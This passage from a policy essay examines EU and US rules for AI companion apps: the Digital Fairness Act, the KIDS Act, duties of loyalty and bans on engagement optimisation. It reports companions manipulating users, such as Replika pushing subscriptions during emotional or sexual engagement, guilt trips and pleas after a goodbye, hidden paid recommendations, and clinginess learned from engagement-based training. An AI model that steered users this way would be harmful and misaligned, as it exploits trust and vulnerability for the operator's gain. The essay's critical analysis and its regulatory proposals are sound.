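The law clinic and BEUC based their proposals partly on six weeks of tests with three invented users on Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. Replika more often urged its user to subscribe when emotional or sexual engagement was high. It also recommended particular supplement brands and medicines, though nothing suggests that anyone had paid for this. Each invented user talked to only one app, so differences between the apps may partly reflect differences between the users.

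SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC want the AI Act to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation as harms even without physical injury, and to impose stricter duties on more immersive companions. They also want EU liability rules that make it easier for victims to prove their case and get compensation for psychological damage. For minors, they propose strong age checks and a ban on sexualised replies, simulated romantic exclusivity and manipulative rewards. They want the Digital Fairness Act to prohibit addictive features, exploitative personalisation and chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

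Lowering the AI Act's threshold would help someone who had become dependent on a companion, but not someone who had only bought a serum on a bad night. The ban on exploitative personalisation would help the serum buyer more, because a regulator could apply it without proving lasting psychological damage.

### What the EU has proposed so far

The Commission published the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It is still a proposal, and Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains the main changes:

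- Article 5 would widen the test for vulnerable consumers to include a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair judgement.
- Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and the Commission could add to a blacklist of designs.
- Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when it uses specially protected data such as health or political opinions.

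The first two changes could help the woman in the example, if a court accepted that a companion's reply is part of an "online interface". The third probably wouldn't, because low self-esteem is not clearly health data. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain it.

The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements across the EU. That is a serious threat to Meta, but the maximum fine would be $1.8 million for a company with $30 million in annual revenue, about what Character.AI's former chief executive reported. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, so companies probably won't have to comply before 2028.

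Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* reports that a leaked draft contained specific provisions for chatbots that simulate personal relationships. The draft's blacklist included constantly pressuring consumers to change a choice they had already made, and presenting refusal of an offer as a mistake. A companion that acted hurt whenever a user declined a subscription would seem to do both. Operators should check how much of the draft's wording the published proposal kept.

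Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see significant advances in the proposed act but question its scope and coherence. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes its bans on manipulative design but objects that it still leaves too much responsibility with users. For example, users would get the option to disable features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). This approach may not suit AI companions, because a plea such as "don't leave me" is part of the conversation and not a separate feature that users can turn off.

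Children would get more specific protection from the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that it is one of the first two EU legislative proposals to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Companions open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", Roeingh (2026) writes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*. By default, they also could not reuse what a minor had said in earlier conversations, unless safety required it. The responsible commissioner said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. That overstates the proposal, which does not ban emotional engagement (Roeingh, 2026).

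### Other ways to limit steering

A duty of loyalty would require the operator to put the user's interests ahead of its own when it uses her trust or her data. Lawyers and trustees already owe such duties, and the legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed similar ones for online companies that hold personal information. The duty would cover tactics that no legislator had thought to list, such as a companion's faint criticism of rival products. But judges would have to decide what a user's interests are, and the operator's directors also owe duties to its shareholders. One practical test is whether the companion would have given the same reply if the operator earned nothing from it. An inspector could sometimes check this by rerunning the conversation without the commercial instructions.

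A limit on emotional data would let a companion use what a user confides to answer her or keep her safe, but not to choose or time an offer. This addresses exploitation more directly than a label does. The limit is easier to apply to advertising software, which records what triggers a promotion, than to a language model that responds to sad messages without storing anything.

A ban on advertising to minors, or inside any companion's replies, would be simpler, because an inspector who found a payment and a reply promoting the product would have most of the evidence needed. Like a register of advertisers, the ban would have to cover benefits other than money, and it would miss preferences that a model had learned without anyone paying for them.

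A ban on optimising for engagement would deal with systems like Chai's, which chose the replies most likely to keep people talking. Such a ban is harder to write, because people also return to a companion that is funny or kind. A narrower rule could forbid using session length, message counts or return visits as training rewards, but a model trained on users' approval might still learn to be clingy. Roeingh notes that the KIDS Act does not expressly address training, even though training can produce the behaviour the Act is meant to prevent.

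### Objections to bans

Advertising funds AI companions for people who can't or won't subscribe. Fewer than one in twenty companion users pays, so an operator that lost its advertising might close the free service, which would hurt poorer users most. This is a strong objection to banning all advertising, but a weaker one to banning it only inside replies, because operators could still sell space beside the chat, where most spending on AI advertising already goes.

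Some users benefit from companions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a 2024 working paper by De Freitas and colleagues that Figueroa cites, found that talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The benefit recurred over a week of use. But in a longer, four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI researchers in 2025, people who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier. Loneliness may lead to heavy use as well as result from it. The evidence is a good reason not to ban companions, but it does not show that they need hidden sponsors or guilt trips to comfort people.

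Adults may also choose fictional companions that try to persuade them, such as a drill sergeant who shames a user into running or a revolutionary who argues with her every night. The user has chosen both the persuader and its aim, so the state has little reason to interfere. That freedom does not cover an aim the operator adds without asking her.

In the United States, the First Amendment would limit some of these bans. Under the Supreme Court's 1980 *Central Hudson* decision, the government may prohibit misleading commercial speech. If an advertisement is truthful and lawful, a restriction must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. A ban on unlabelled paid recommendations would probably survive, but a ban on labelled ones would be much more vulnerable. Courts have not resolved whether a chatbot's output counts as speech under the First Amendment.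 In May 2025, a federal judge declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, and the parties settled in January 2026 before a final ruling.

Political speech gets stronger protection, and rightly so, because a law against "ideological manipulation" would let officials decide which opinions count as manipulation. China's companion rules already combine protection from psychological pressure with limits on what companions may say about history. Requiring operators to disclose their political instructions carries less of that risk, because officials would check whether the disclosure was complete rather than whether an opinion was acceptable.

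Vague bans are also hard to enforce. Roeingh asks when attachment becomes dependency, and notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Messages that are harmless individually can do harm over months, so a company can't easily test for the harm before release. Limiting memory can also be dangerous. A companion that forgets a child's suicidal thoughts may miss them the next day, which is why the KIDS Act has its safety exception. Legislators can avoid much of this vagueness by banning specific acts, such as begging a user to stay after she says goodbye, and leaving broader patterns to inspectors.

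### Matching the response to the steering

The recommendations below are for adults. For minors, there is a good case for also banning all advertising inside replies and the use of engagement measures as training rewards, because children are less able to recognise a sales pitch or judge when to stop chatting.

| Kind of steering | Main response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled advertisement beside the chat that ignores what the user has confided | Disclosure | She can recognise and ignore it, and it helps pay for free access |
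| Sponsored products after she asks what to buy | Disclosure, in a separate list | She has chosen to shop, but still needs an unpaid answer to compare |
| Unlabelled paid recommendation | Prohibition | It misleads her about its purpose, and existing law already covers much of it |
| Labelled advertisement in the companion's own voice | Prohibition, where constitutional law allows | Labels have had little effect on choices, and the operator is selling trust that it gained by offering care |
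| Offers timed to distress, quarrels or sexual arousal | Prohibition, with inspection to find them | They exploit a weakness even if she knows about them, and outsiders rarely see the trigger |
| Guilt, hooks or restraint after a goodbye | Prohibition of listed tactics, except in role-play she has chosen | Outside tests can detect them, and she has already said what she wants |
| Training for engagement | Inspection | Good companions also bring people back, so someone must compare the training goal with its effects |
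| Brand preference that nobody paid for | Inspection, then correction | There is no sponsor to disclose, and the operator may not know about it |
| Political instructions from the owner | Disclosure, with inspection to check that it is complete | Users need to know, but a ban would let officials police opinions |
| Political slant inherited from a model | Inspection and published test results | The operator may not have chosen it, and no model is neutral on everything |
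| Political limits that a government imposes | Disclosure of the subjects affected | The operator can't lawfully ignore the limits, though the same government may forbid it to list them |
| Persuasion towards a goal the user chose | Disclosure of any other interest | Adults may ask someone to change their minds, but should know who else benefits |
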